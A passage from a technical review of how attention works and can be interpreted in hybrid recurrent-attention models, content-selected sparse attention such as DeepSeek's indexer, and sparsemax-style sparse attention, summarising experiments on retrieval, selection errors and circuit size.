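Tang and colleagues repeated the test on 1,500-token prompts to rule out that high-scoring layers are just sensitive to any change, and got a quite different ranking. But prompts that short fit inside the window, so switching a layer changes nothing and the scores should be zero apart from rounding errors. The control therefore can't separate a need for distant text from general sensitivity. It does show that the scores on long prompts, which were 86 times larger, are more than numerical noise. The study also covers only one model and one benchmark.

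### What the recurrent layers contribute

A global layer can fetch the right item only if its query matches that item. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) investigated where the query comes from in hybrids with recurrent layers. In each prompt, they listed eight key-value pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, in repeating groups of three recurrent layers followed by a global one. When they cut the model off after various layers, it could answer only if they kept the layers through at least layer 19, a global layer. From the last token of the prompt, that layer put 0.83 of its attention weight on the correct pair.

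They then disabled recurrent layers while leaving every global layer intact. Removing the first recurrent layer cut accuracy to at most 0.05 in all the models they tested this way. On its own, this drop is weak evidence about retrieval, because disabling the recurrent computation in the whole first block of three layers raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 1,059, so the model was broken in general. When they replaced that block with a fixed linear map applied to each token separately, which cannot move information between positions, accuracy on the dictionary task returned to 1.00. The first block evidently puts each token's identity into a form that later layers need, but it doesn't have to fetch information from other positions.

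The recurrent block just before layer 19 supplies the target of the search. Zeng and colleagues took two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied this block's output at the last position from one run into the other. In 99% of pairs, the model answered the question from the other prompt. Copying the output of any other recurrent block had no effect. Copying the block's recurrent memory from just before the last token also redirected the answer in 99% of pairs, so the memory already held the target by then.

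To check whether the block shaped the query or the keys, they computed one of the two without the block and left the other unchanged. They measured selectivity, the log of the weight on the correct entry minus the average log weight on the other entries.

| Attention in layer 19 | Selectivity |
|---|---|
| Normal query and keys | 5.45 |
| Query computed without the block | 1.36 |
| Keys computed without the block | 4.80 |

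The block mainly builds the query. A plot of layer 19's attention weights would correctly show the model attending to "mango=wood", but layers that have no attention weights to plot determined which entry it attended to.

Removing the same block also shows that a block can matter even when accuracy doesn't change without it. Layer 19's weight on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 1.00 because later global layers recovered the answer. The much smaller Qwen3.5-0.8B has less of this redundancy, and removing the corresponding block cut its accuracy to 0.13. In the 27-billion-parameter model, copying any single block did not redirect the answer, but copying several at once did so in 98% of cases.

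*The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) reports a similar division of labour in two-step questions. A prompt might say that Alice has the ball and is in the garden, then ask where the ball is. Recurrent layers carried "Alice" forward until a global layer used it to look up "garden". In the hybrid Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of the shift toward the answer on one version of the task, although only four of the model's layers have attention.

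But retrieval sometimes continued after the last global layer. In four of the seven hybrids tested, writing a different fact into the memory of the later recurrent layers multiplied the odds of the answer based on that fact by 1.3 to 2.7. Recurrent layers can therefore retrieve information to some extent, and cutting attention connections would not reveal this.

Some distant information affects the output mainly through recurrence. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B, process a context. The researchers then erased either the recurrent memory or the keys and values stored for attention before giving the model the question. The table gives accuracy relative to the intact model.

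| What remained from the context | Looking up an exact item | Answering in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values for attention | 64–98% | About 1% |
| Recurrent memory | 0% | 70–80% |

After a model read "Answer only in French" and was left with only its keys and values, it could identify French as the requested language but kept answering in English. Erasing half of what a model has stored is unnatural, so Afendulev and colleagues also combined the keys and values from one context with the recurrent memory from another. In at least 99% of cases, the answer gave the fact from the first context in the language requested in the second. An early instruction can therefore shape a whole answer even though the global layers don't make the model follow it.

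The zero for exact lookup is consistent with the findings of Kale and colleagues, who measured shifts in the odds of an answer rather than whether recurrence alone could produce it. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a milder version of the same split in Qwen3.5. Switching off attention did more harm on questions that required retrieval, and switching off recurrence did more harm when the model predicted ordinary text.

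### Global layers also work locally

Global layers also attend to nearby text. Bandarkar and colleagues compared four recurrent hybrids with similar models that have no recurrent layers. The hybrids' global layers consistently gave a larger share of their attention weight to the most recent tokens than those in the comparison models. One possible reason is that the few global layers in a hybrid also handle some local processing. The models in most pairs were also trained differently, so the mix of layers may not be the only cause.

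This finding is compatible with global layers fetching the distant information. A layer could put 95% of its attention weight on nearby tokens and still be the only one that retrieves a name from far back.

Bandarkar and colleagues measured how similarly a model represents a sentence and its translation at each layer. In recurrent hybrids, the similarity changed abruptly around global layers, especially the first. Sliding-window hybrids such as OLMo 3 showed no such jumps and looked much like models with only global attention. The type of layer therefore appears to affect how a recurrent hybrid is organised more than it affects a sliding-window one. The measure does not show which layers retrieve distant facts.

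Global layers may also need only a small part of the text at a time. Batista and colleagues limited global layers in six hybrids to a recent window, the first 256 tokens and a small set of earlier tokens chosen to match the current query. With limits tuned for each layer, the models kept their accuracy on 21 long-text datasets. However, the models still processed the prompt with full attention, and in gpt-oss-120b most of the global layers had to stay unrestricted. The useful tokens change with the query, so a layer may need access to the whole text even if it uses little of it at each step.

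An investigator can use the layer types to decide where to look first. If a hybrid repeats a name from 50,000 tokens back, the investigator can start by cutting the connections from its global layers to that name. A large drop in the name's probability would suggest that those layers fetched it. To explain why they attended to that name, the investigator has to examine how earlier layers built the query. Where those earlier layers are recurrent, this requires intervening on their outputs or memories.

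## Content-selected attention: the model picks its inputs

A fixed window cannot single out the useful tokens, because they change with the query. In content-selected attention, a small extra component ranks the earlier tokens for each query, and the layer attends only to the highest-ranked ones. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes an influential version called DeepSeek Sparse Attention.

### How the indexer chooses

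The component that ranks the tokens is called an indexer. For the position $t$ that is attending, it gives each candidate token $s$ a score:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_j w_{t,j}\,\text{ReLU}\left(q_{t,j}\cdot k_s\right)$$

The sum runs over the indexer's small heads. The queries $q_{t,j}$ and head weights $w_{t,j}$ come from the state at $t$, and the key $k_s$ comes from the state at $s$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The layer keeps the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores and runs ordinary attention on only those, so the selection acts as a mask before the softmax. In a text of 128K (131,072) tokens, the last position attends to one token in 64.

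In a small example with invented numbers, the text is "Anna lost her keys yesterday and", the last position is attending, and the layer keeps two tokens. The indexer has two heads, with weights of 1 and 0.5.

| Token | Match in head 1 | Match in head 2 | Index score | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 3 | −2 | 3.0 | Yes |
| lost | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | No |
| her | 1 | −1 | 1.0 | No |
| keys | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | Yes |
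| yesterday | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | No |
| and | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | No |

For "Anna", the negative match counts as zero, so the score is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.0. All the layer's attention heads can now attend only to "Anna" and "keys". Suppose most of them resemble head A below, but head B does not.

| Attention weights | Anna | lost | her | keys | yesterday | and |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, all tokens | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
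| Head A, selected tokens | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B, all tokens | 0.04 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Head B, selected tokens | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

Head B would have put most of its weight on "lost" if all tokens had been available. After selection, its weight appears sharply concentrated on "keys", but only because "lost" was missing from the list. In DeepSeek-V3.2, 128 attention heads share each list.

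### Training the indexer to imitate attention

DeepSeek started from an existing model with full attention. In a short first stage of 2.1 billion tokens, it froze everything except the indexers. For each query, it added up the attention weights of all heads and rescaled them to sum to one, which gave a target $p_t$. It then trained the indexer to match this target by minimising

$$\mathcal L=\sum_t \text{KL}\left(p_t\parallel\text{softmax}(I_t)\right)$$

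In the second stage, DeepSeek turned on selection and trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens. It trained the main model only to predict the next token and the indexer only to match the attention weights, now for just the selected tokens.

The indexer is therefore trained to predict attention, not directly to find tokens that improve the model's prediction, so its lists can inherit the problems of attention weights, including attention sinks. In *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026), the indexer had a high chance of selecting the opening block of text in every layer and head, although nothing forced it to. *LISA* (2026) shows the 256 tokens that a similar indexer selected in each of two examples. Most were recent, and the rest included punctuation and attention sinks.

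### Blocks, compressed entries and current models

Native Sparse Attention (NSA) and Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA), both from 2025, select whole blocks of neighbouring tokens. MoBA averages the keys in each block and compares the query with the average. NSA takes its block scores from a separate attention branch that works on compressed keys. Selecting blocks suits the hardware better than selecting scattered tokens. However, a selected block may contain only one useful token, and the list of selected blocks does not show which token that is.

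Several large models of late 2026 use learned selection. *AttentionIndex* (Park and Hwu, 2026) lists DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek-V4 and GLM-5.3 as using DeepSeek's method. LongCat-2.0, from the Chinese company Meituan, uses a variant that Zan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *LongCat Sparse Attention*.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes layers that compress groups of tokens into single entries and then select among the entries, so the list of selected inputs no longer identifies individual tokens. According to *StreamIndex* (2026), each group has four tokens, and a query keeps 512 or 1,024 entries. These layers also attend to a small window of recent tokens, while other layers attend to the whole text in a more heavily compressed form. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a later model with sliding windows in its first two layers and a newer form of compressed selection in the rest.

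Grouping can make retrieval depend on where a fact falls relative to the group boundaries. In *HISA*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested GLM-5.3-Flash, whose indexer ranks groups of four tokens. The model's accuracy varied by up to 5.9 percentage points depending on the fact's alignment with these groups. When they made the indexer rank single tokens instead, without retraining the model, the gap shrank to 2.7 points. The uncertainty range for this reduction included zero, so the improvement may be due to chance.

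### What the list establishes

When a model selects single tokens, the list of selected tokens records exactly which tokens a layer could read directly at one position. A token missing from the list contributes no key or value to the layer's attention, whereas a token with a tiny weight under global attention still contributes both.

This guarantee is weaker than the one a fixed window gives, because every token's score can affect which tokens are selected. In the example, a slight change to the state at "lost" does not change the output at "and", as long as the other states stay fixed. A larger change that raised the index score of "lost" from 2.0 to 2.6 would remove "keys" from the list and change the output. A gradient would therefore show no influence from "lost" in this layer, even though replacing the word could have a large effect.

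The list also carries no information in short texts because, as Xu and colleagues point out, the model selects every candidate when a position has no more candidates than the list has places.

In long texts, the lists of selected inputs have too many entries for a person to read. DeepSeek-V3.2 makes a list of up to 2,048 entries in each of its 61 layers, so the lists for a single predicted token contain up to 124,928 entries, many of them repeats.

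### The answer line in a LongCat model

Zan and colleagues examined what a LongCat indexer selected in a text of about 6,000 tokens. The text contained 78 lines, each pairing a long random code (the key) with another (the value), and ended with a question asking for the value of one key. In layer 26, the indexer selected an average of 58% of the tokens in the answer line for the question's tokens, compared with an average of 22% across all lines. Within the answer line, it selected the key, the value and the connecting "is:" more often than the surrounding words. It also selected the task description at the start of the text unusually often.

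The percentages leave out the sliding window. This model always keeps the first 16 tokens and the latest 1,024, and the indexer fills the remaining places, about 1,000 of them. With about 5,000 tokens to choose from, an average near 20% is what the size of the list would produce. The answer line had roughly 75 tokens, so selecting 58% of it filled about 45 places, and over 90% of the indexer's choices were outside that line. A reader who compared whole lines could have found the right one, but most of the individual tokens selected would have been distractors.

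This evidence is encouraging but limited, since it comes from one text and one layer. The text was also only about three times as long as the list, while these models can handle texts hundreds of times longer.

The same example shows why a token's presence on the list is weak evidence that the model needed it. Zan and colleagues compared the lists in four layers with the 2,048 tokens that had the largest weights under full attention. The average overlap was 56% to 66%, depending on the layer, yet the selected tokens held 95% to 98% of the full attention weight. Evidently a few tokens carry most of the weight, and many of the other selected tokens could be swapped for unselected ones with little change in the total attention weight.

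### Selected but unused, unselected but needed

In *Learning What Matters*, Allchin (2026) tested whether attention picks out the inputs that an answer depends on. The models were transformers with 10.7 million parameters, trained on texts of 32 stored records followed by a query. Because the tasks were artificial, Allchin knew in advance which records determined each answer. Allchin masked records in every layer and checked whether the answer changed.

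In one task, the text stored several values under the same key and only the latest was correct. The smallest set of records that held 90% of the attention weight at the answer position had 13 to 15 records and included an outdated value in every example. In the masking experiments, only about 1.5 records per example determined the answer. An indexer that imitated this attention perfectly would therefore select many records that don't affect the answer.

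The opposite error occurred in a task where the queried record pointed to a second record, which pointed to a third that held the value. Allchin trained a selector to imitate attention at the answer position and applied its choices to the whole model. For one model, the selector always kept the first and third records and never the second, and accuracy fell to 37%. The model had followed the link through the second record in earlier layers and at earlier positions, so the answer position did not need to attend to that record.

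When each query in each layer made its own selection, as in DeepSeek's method, choosing by attention gave 94% to 100% accuracy. But the list of inputs selected at the answer position could still omit the middle record, even though the answer depended on it. To rule out a token's influence, an investigator would also have to check the lists at other positions and in earlier layers.

Some layers also reuse a list computed for an earlier layer. In *IndexCache*, Bai, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed three quarters of the indexers from a 30-billion-parameter model and let the affected layers reuse an earlier layer's list, with negligible loss of quality. GLM-5.2 computes one list for every four layers, according to *Multi-layer Indexer* (Dilbaz, Krishna and colleagues, 2026). When a layer reuses a list, the tokens on it are those that ranked highly for the earlier layer's state.

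The similarity between layers' own choices varies by model. Bai and colleagues found that adjacent layers shared 70% to 100% of their selected tokens. Dilbaz and colleagues divided the number of tokens that adjacent layers shared by the number of distinct tokens across both layers' lists, and got about 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 for GLM-5. If the lists are equally long, adjacent layers share about 59% of their tokens in the first model and 41% in the second.

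Lists from different layers can also complement one another. *SAS* (2026) compares a selector trained directly on next-token prediction with one trained to imitate attention. The first selector was better, although its choices covered less of the attention weight in each layer. Combined across layers, its choices included more of the blocks that full attention favoured, so judging each layer's list separately would have ranked the two selectors wrongly.

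### Why a token made the list

The list of selected tokens doesn't show why the indexer ranked them as it did. An index score is simpler than an attention weight in one respect, because it depends only on the states at the two positions and not on the scores of other tokens. An investigator can split the score into contributions from each of the indexer's heads (DeepSeek-V3.2 has 64 per layer). But a large contribution from one head does not show what in the two states produced the match. Finding that out would take something like Kamath and colleagues' method of breaking attention scores into pairs of features.

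The ranking may also be less informative when a model and its selector learn together. *Routing Absorption in Sparse Attention* (Aquino-Michaels, 2026) compared learned selection with fixed random selection in a 31-million-parameter model. The table gives the model's perplexity.

| What the training changed | Learned selection | Random selection |
|---|---|---|
| Model and selector together | 48.7 | 49.8 |
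| Selector only, model frozen | 37.3 | 46.9 |

When the small model could adapt, it did almost as well with random choices as with learned ones. DeepSeek's indexer first learns to imitate a frozen model, which should help, but nearly all of its later training happens alongside the main model. The small model also used gates that scaled attention weights instead of removing tokens, so the result may not apply to DeepSeek's method.

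### Changing the selection

The most direct evidence about what selection does comes from replacing a model's choices. *Lost in a Few Heads* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) studied models that select blocks of 64 tokens. As in the LongCat example, the models had to find one key among many lookalikes and return its value. Zhang and Chen changed which blocks the heads could read without altering the models' parameters.

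| Blocks available | InfLLM-V2-8B, 32K tokens | MiniCPM4.1-8B, 64K tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own selection | 63.1% | 54.1% |
| Same number of blocks, ranked by actual attention weight | 95.3% | 97.5% |
| All blocks in three groups of heads, own selection elsewhere | 96.0% | 97.5% |
| Own selection in those three groups, all blocks elsewhere | 65.2% | 61.8% |
| All blocks in every head | 97.8% | 97.1% |

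The selector picked enough blocks but ranked the one with the answer too low to include it. Almost all of the loss came from three of the model's 64 groups of heads (the heads in a group share keys and values). These heads attended to the answer whenever its block was available. When it wasn't, their weights went to other text, as head B's did in the example. The selector left the block out by mistake, so the omission doesn't show that the heads had no use for the answer.

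Zhang and Chen trace most of these mistakes to averaging. Suppose one key in a block has an attention score that exceeds its neighbours' by $\Delta$, while every key in a competing block scores $\delta$ above that same background. With $L$ tokens per block and averages over $w$ keys, the block with the single strong key holds more attention weight if

$$\Delta>\delta+\ln L$$

but the competing block has the higher average if $\Delta<w\delta$. In these models, $L=64$ and $w=32$. With $\delta=1$, the block with the answer deserves the higher rank once $\Delta$ exceeds about 5.2, but the average favours the competitor until $\Delta$ reaches 32.

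Selecting single tokens avoids this problem. On the same kind of task, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered every question correctly with its normal lists at 32K, 64K and 128K tokens. When Zhang and Chen let it attend to every token, it scored 100%, 100% and 98%. The model therefore did not need direct access to the unselected tokens for this task, though scores so close to the maximum could hide small effects.

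Letting a model attend to more tokens can even lower its performance. For InfLLM-V2-8B, opening all blocks to the three groups of heads lowered the score for finding the most common words in a text from 45.5 to 33.9. A selector can thus affect an answer by excluding tokens as well as by including them.

These experiments change the selection for whole heads or whole models and measure average accuracy. Zhang and Chen also cite a 2026 counterfactual study by Ren and colleagues as evidence that sparse attention can change what a model relies on in ways that don't show up in average accuracy. None of the replacement experiments described here removes individual tokens from DeepSeek's lists to find out which ones a particular answer needed. Such a test would have to prevent the next-ranked token from filling the gap, or it would measure the effect of replacing a token instead of removing it.

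## Experiments on whether sparser attention is easier to read

DeepSeek's indexer limits what a layer can attend to in order to save computation. Other researchers have tried to make models easier to understand by making attention sparse, so that most attention weights are exactly zero. Experiments on this have had mixed results. Meister and colleagues found no evidence that sparse weights show more clearly which inputs a model used, but Draye and colleagues found that sparse attention greatly reduces the number of model parts that produce a given behaviour.

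### Replacing the softmax

Sparsemax, which Martins and Astudillo introduced in 2016, replaces the softmax with a function that can give permitted positions a weight of exactly zero. Of all the sets of weights that add up to one, with none below zero, it picks the set closest to the scores $z$:

$$\text{sparsemax}(z)=\arg\min_{p}\lVert p-z\rVert^2,\qquad p_i=\max(z_i-\tau,\,0)$$

The threshold $\tau$ takes whatever value makes the weights add up to one. Any position that scores below it gets a weight of zero.

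Entmax is a family of functions that runs from the softmax to sparsemax. With a shape parameter $\beta$ above 1, the weights are

$$p_i=\max\left((\beta-1)z_i-\tau,\,0\right)^{1/(\beta-1)}$$

At $\beta=2$ this is sparsemax, and as $\beta$ approaches 1 it becomes the softmax. The table shows three members of the family applied to the scores for "her" in "Anna lost her keys yesterday", without a causal mask.

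| Token | Score | Softmax | Entmax, β = 1.5 | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| lost | 1 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0 |
| her | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| keys | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| yesterday | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

The sparsemax threshold here is 1.25. The score of "lost" could rise from 1 to 1.25 without changing any weight, but beyond that "lost" would take weight from "Anna" and "keys". Unlike a zero from a fixed mask, a zero from sparsemax therefore depends on the input.

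Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019), in *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, used entmax in translation models and learned $\beta$ separately for each head. BLEU scores on four language pairs were 0.1 to 0.9 points higher than with softmax, but training ran at about three quarters of the speed. Some heads became very sparse, while others stayed close to softmax.

They also reported that sparsity makes the model easier to interpret, citing the roles of individual heads as evidence. For example, heads that attend mainly to the previous token gave it a median weight of 93.5% with the softmax and 95.9% with a learned $\beta$. Another kind of head joins the pieces of words that the tokeniser has split. On a score for this behaviour, no head in the softmax model exceeded 80%, and the best head in the adaptive model reached 89.8%.

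Part of this sharpening may come from the function itself, since the weight on "Anna" in the example rises from 0.45 to 0.75 with the same scores. Not every readable head was sparse. One head linked question words to the question mark at the end of the sentence, and its learned $\beta$ was 1.05, which is almost softmax. Similar heads appeared in all three versions of the model and gave the question mark at least 97% of their weight. Correia and colleagues suggest that sparse attention might ease the problems Jain and Wallace raised, but say that they analyzed how heads behave, not how to explain predictions.

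### Does a short list of states give a short list of inputs?

Meister and colleagues tested sparse attention as an explanation of models' predictions. They used three binary classification tasks: long film reviews (IMDb), short film reviews (SST) and newsgroup posts by topic (20News). One set of models used a bidirectional LSTM encoder, which is a recurrent network, and the other used a small transformer encoder with two layers and one attention head per layer. In both, an attention layer combined the encoder's states into one vector for the classifier. With ordinary attention, the models were 79% to 91% accurate.

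Besides the softmax and sparsemax, they used sparsegen, which has an adjustable degree of sparsity $\lambda$. In its simplest form, it is sparsemax with rescaled scores:

$$\arg\min_p\left(\lVert p-z\rVert^2-\lambda\lVert p\rVert^2\right)=\text{sparsemax}\left(\frac{z}{1-\lambda}\right),\qquad \lambda<1$$

For the scores in the example, $\lambda=-1$ gives "Anna" 0.58, "keys" 0.33 and "lost" 0.08, while $\lambda=0.5$ gives "Anna" all the weight.

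Meister and colleagues checked whether each state mainly represented a single token. They computed each input token's share of the state's gradient and took the normalised entropy of these shares, which is 0 if one token has the entire share and 1 if all tokens have equal shares.

| Encoder | Attention | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
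| Transformer | Softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer | Sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

Reviews in Jain and Wallace's version of the data average 179 tokens. At that length, an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to an even split over about 42 tokens, so finding three states with non-zero weight doesn't narrow the input down to three words.

Meister and colleagues also suspect that sparse attention encourages the encoder to mix words more. If the classifier can read only a few states, training may concentrate information in them. The table doesn't support this. More mixing should raise the entropy, but it fell in five of the six comparisons, usually by less than a standard deviation.

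Their second, less direct argument comes from an experiment that followed Wiegreffe and Pinter in pushing attention as far as possible from its original weights. When they froze the rest of the LSTM model, accuracy on IMDb fell from 90% to 76%. When they trained the whole model this way, accuracy stayed at 90%, although the attention weights were just as far from the originals. The retrained encoder had probably moved the useful information to the states that now received weight. An encoder could respond to enforced sparsity in the same way, but this experiment did not test sparsity.

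### A sign that does not match the text

The next test measured the inputs' influence on the prediction directly, without examining the states. The entropy of the inputs' gradient shares was high in every model and at every degree of sparsity. It should have been low if sparse attention made a model rely on a few words, because the gradient shares would then be concentrated on those words.

The direction of the trend is harder to establish. Meister and colleagues report these correlations between $\lambda$ and the entropy:

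| Encoder | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.935 | −0.675 | −0.866 |
| Transformer | −0.830 | −0.409 | −0.810 |

In the formula above, a larger $\lambda$ means sparser attention, and the paper states that an entropy of 1 means equal influence. A negative correlation therefore means that the entropy falls as attention gets sparser, and the inputs' influence becomes more concentrated. But the text next to the table says that the entropy increases with sparsity. The version in the 2021 conference proceedings has the same mismatch. Either the signs in the table or the sentence interpreting them must be wrong.

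If the table is right, sparser attention did make the models rely on somewhat fewer words, which is evidence in favour of sparsity. The strength of that evidence is unknown because the correlations are values of Kendall's $\tau$, which depends only on rankings. A value of −0.935 could reflect a large drop in entropy or a tiny one. The mismatch does not affect the broader finding that no small set of influential words emerged, because that finding rests on the high level of the entropy.

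### Better agreement with states, not with inputs

Meister and colleagues then repeated Jain and Wallace's comparison between attention weights and other measures of importance. On IMDb, the correlation between attention and the importance of the inputs fell as they increased $\lambda$, which surprised them. Their appendix compares the softmax with sparsemax on all three datasets. The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ between the attention weights and gradient shares, first with the softmax and then with sparsemax.

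| Gradient shares of | Encoder | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | LSTM | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.25 → 0.45 |
| Inputs | Transformer | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.72 → 0.67 |
| States | LSTM | 0.77 → 0.98 | 0.78 → 0.98 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| States | Transformer | 0.76 → 0.92 | 0.62 → 0.76 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

Measured with gradients, agreement between attention and the inputs fell in four of the six cases and rose in two, including a large rise for the LSTM on SST. When measured with word removal, it fell in three cases and rose in three. These results do not support a general claim that sparsity weakens or strengthens the link between attention and inputs.

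Agreement with the states usually rose, in the LSTM almost to a perfect 1. Much of this follows from the formula. The classifier reads $c=\sum_i\alpha_ih_i$, and if the attention weights stay fixed, the gradient for state $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}=\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c}$$

The vector $\partial f/\partial c$ is the same for every state, so each state's share of the gradient equals its attention weight. The agreement is imperfect only because changing a state can also change the weights. With sparsemax, a state well below the threshold has a weight of exactly zero and doesn't affect the other weights, so its importance is also exactly zero.

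Meister and colleagues acknowledge that sparse attention thus gives a more accurate list of the states that the last step used, but a reader who wants to know which words mattered still has to find out what those states contain. The experiments used small classifiers with a single layer of sparse attention on top, and Meister and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. They also cite a contrary result from 2020, in which Treviso and Martins found that sparse attention made their own kind of explanation more useful.

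### Removing connections from a trained language model

Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in every layer, starting from language models that others had already trained. Their gates act on the weights after the softmax, and the gate from position $i$ to position $j$ is open with probability

$$\Pr(A_{ij}=1)=\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of open connections. Training minimises that number on condition that the prediction loss $\mathcal L$ stays at or below a target $\mathcal L^*$:

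$$\max_{\mu>0}\;\min_{\theta}\left[\sum_{\text{layers}}\sum_{i,j}\sigma(q_i\cdot k_j)+\mu\left(\mathcal L-\mathcal L^*\right)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. While the loss is below the target, the multiplier $\mu$ shrinks and training closes more gates. When the loss rises above the target, $\mu$ grows until the loss returns to it. Nobody has to choose the number of connections in advance, and it can vary between heads and texts.

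| Model | Original loss | Target loss | Connections left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target losses. These targets allow perplexity to rise by about 2% in GPT-2 and 4% in OLMo, although the abstract describes the result as retaining the original loss. The increases are small given that more than 99% of the connections were removed.

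In a text of 64 tokens, 0.22% is between five and nine connections per head, depending on whether the percentage includes pairs that the causal mask forbids. Most positions in most heads therefore attend to nothing. Selecting a fixed number of tokens per query, as DeepSeek's method does, could not make attention this sparse, because even one token per query would give 64 connections per head.

A head with all its gates closed adds nothing to the state, so it doesn't need an attention sink. In the original GPT-2, the first token's share of attention rose after the early layers and stayed high, but in the sparse version it dropped sharply after the first three layers and was close to zero from the sixth layer on.

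Draye and colleagues also trained two four-layer models from scratch to add two-digit numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with sparse attention. Both gave correct sums. In the ordinary model, attention was spread widely over the digits. In the sparse model's first layer, each digit of the answer attended to the digits that had to be added to produce it. In the second layer, it attended to the carry only when there was one, so a person could read the method of addition from the attention plot.

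### How many parts does a behaviour need?

For the language models, Draye and colleagues measured circuit size. They gave each model pairs of prompts that differed in one detail, so that one prompt called for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. They scored each head by how far activation patching between the two prompts lowered the model's preference for the right answer. Then they froze all but the highest-scoring heads and counted how many they had to leave unfrozen to preserve 90% of that preference. They did the same for individual connections.

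On the task of continuing a repeated string of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 of its 144 heads, while the sparse version needed 9. These nine heads also had cleaner attention patterns, with each position attending to a single earlier one at a fixed distance. On the other tasks, such as working out which of two people receives a gift or completing a year so that it falls after one already mentioned, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

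Some of the reduction in connections is automatic, because a connection with a closed gate cannot be part of a circuit. The sparse GPT-2 has about 450 times fewer open connections than the original, so although its circuit has 97 times fewer connections, it uses a larger fraction of those available than the original's circuit does. The reduction in the number of heads needed is less automatic and perhaps more informative, though at the low end it is only 1.4 times.

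### "The opposite of 'large' is"

A circuit of heads and connections shows where information moved, but not what the information was. To find that out, Draye and colleagues used attribution graphs, maps of features that Kamath and colleagues extended to attention. Draye's team trained cross-layer transcoders, substitute networks that express the output of the feed-forward networks as a sum of a few recognisable features, and drew arrows to show how one feature affects another.

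When an arrow runs between two positions, the effect must have passed through attention. To find out which heads and key–query pairs carried it, the researchers measured how much the arrow's strength changed when they froze one head or one pair. Over ten graphs, accounting for 90% of an arrow's strength took on average 16.1 times fewer key–query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads in the sparse GPT-2 than in the original. The time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes, because closed connections need no calculation.

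One example of what the smaller number makes possible is the analysis of the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", followed by an opening quotation mark, which the model should continue with "small". The analysis had three steps.

1. The graph had an arrow from features for largeness, at the position of "large", to the prediction "small" at the last position.
2. In the sparse model, five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of this arrow. All five read from "large" and wrote to the last position, side by side. In the original GPT-2, the same share took more than forty heads.
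3. Draye and colleagues then looked for what had produced the five queries and keys. The queries came mainly from features for quoted text at the last position. The keys came from features for "large" and also from features for "opposite".

This agrees with what Kamath and colleagues had found for a similar prompt. The third step would have taken far more work with forty heads.

The example also shows the difficulty that Meister and colleagues described. A plot of the five connections would highlight only "large", but "opposite" matters just as much to a person answering the question. In the model, "opposite" helped to determine the keys at the position of "large", so its information must have arrived there through earlier layers. Even with only five connections, the labels do not list every input that mattered, and the investigators found "opposite" by tracing the keys back.

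### How far the positive result reaches

The training texts were short, 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo. Draye and colleagues later tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model, with about 0.4% of its connections open, on texts of 8,192 tokens. It retrieved hidden items about as often as an ordinary version (91.9% against 91.8% on one test, 92.2% against 92.5% on another). Sparsity therefore need not damage retrieval at that length, but they did not measure whether the circuits stay small there. The tasks on which they did measure circuits were also simple, with a single correct word or a narrow range of them.

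A more basic limit is that the sparse model is a different model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads for two tasks in the sparse and the original GPT-2, 40% to 50% were the same. For individual connections, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. They regard this reorganisation as the purpose of the training and did not try to preserve the original circuits. The nine-head circuit for copying therefore explains the sparse GPT-2 but is weak evidence about how the original copies. A developer who wants attention that is easier to read has to deploy the sparse model.

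The sparse version of GPT-2 had a week of training that the original did not, so a dense model with the same additional training would have been a better comparison. Further training alone is unlikely to remove 99% of the connections in a circuit, but it might explain some of the smaller differences in the number of heads.

Because the gates come after the softmax, tokens behind closed gates can still affect the output, and the effect could be large. Suppose one position has a dot product of 5 with the query and 50 others have −5. Their gates are open with probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. GPT-2 divides the dot products by 8 before the softmax, which makes the exponentials 1.87 and 0.54. If only the first gate is open, the weight that passes through it is

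$$\frac{1.87}{1.87+50\times0.54}\approx0.065$$

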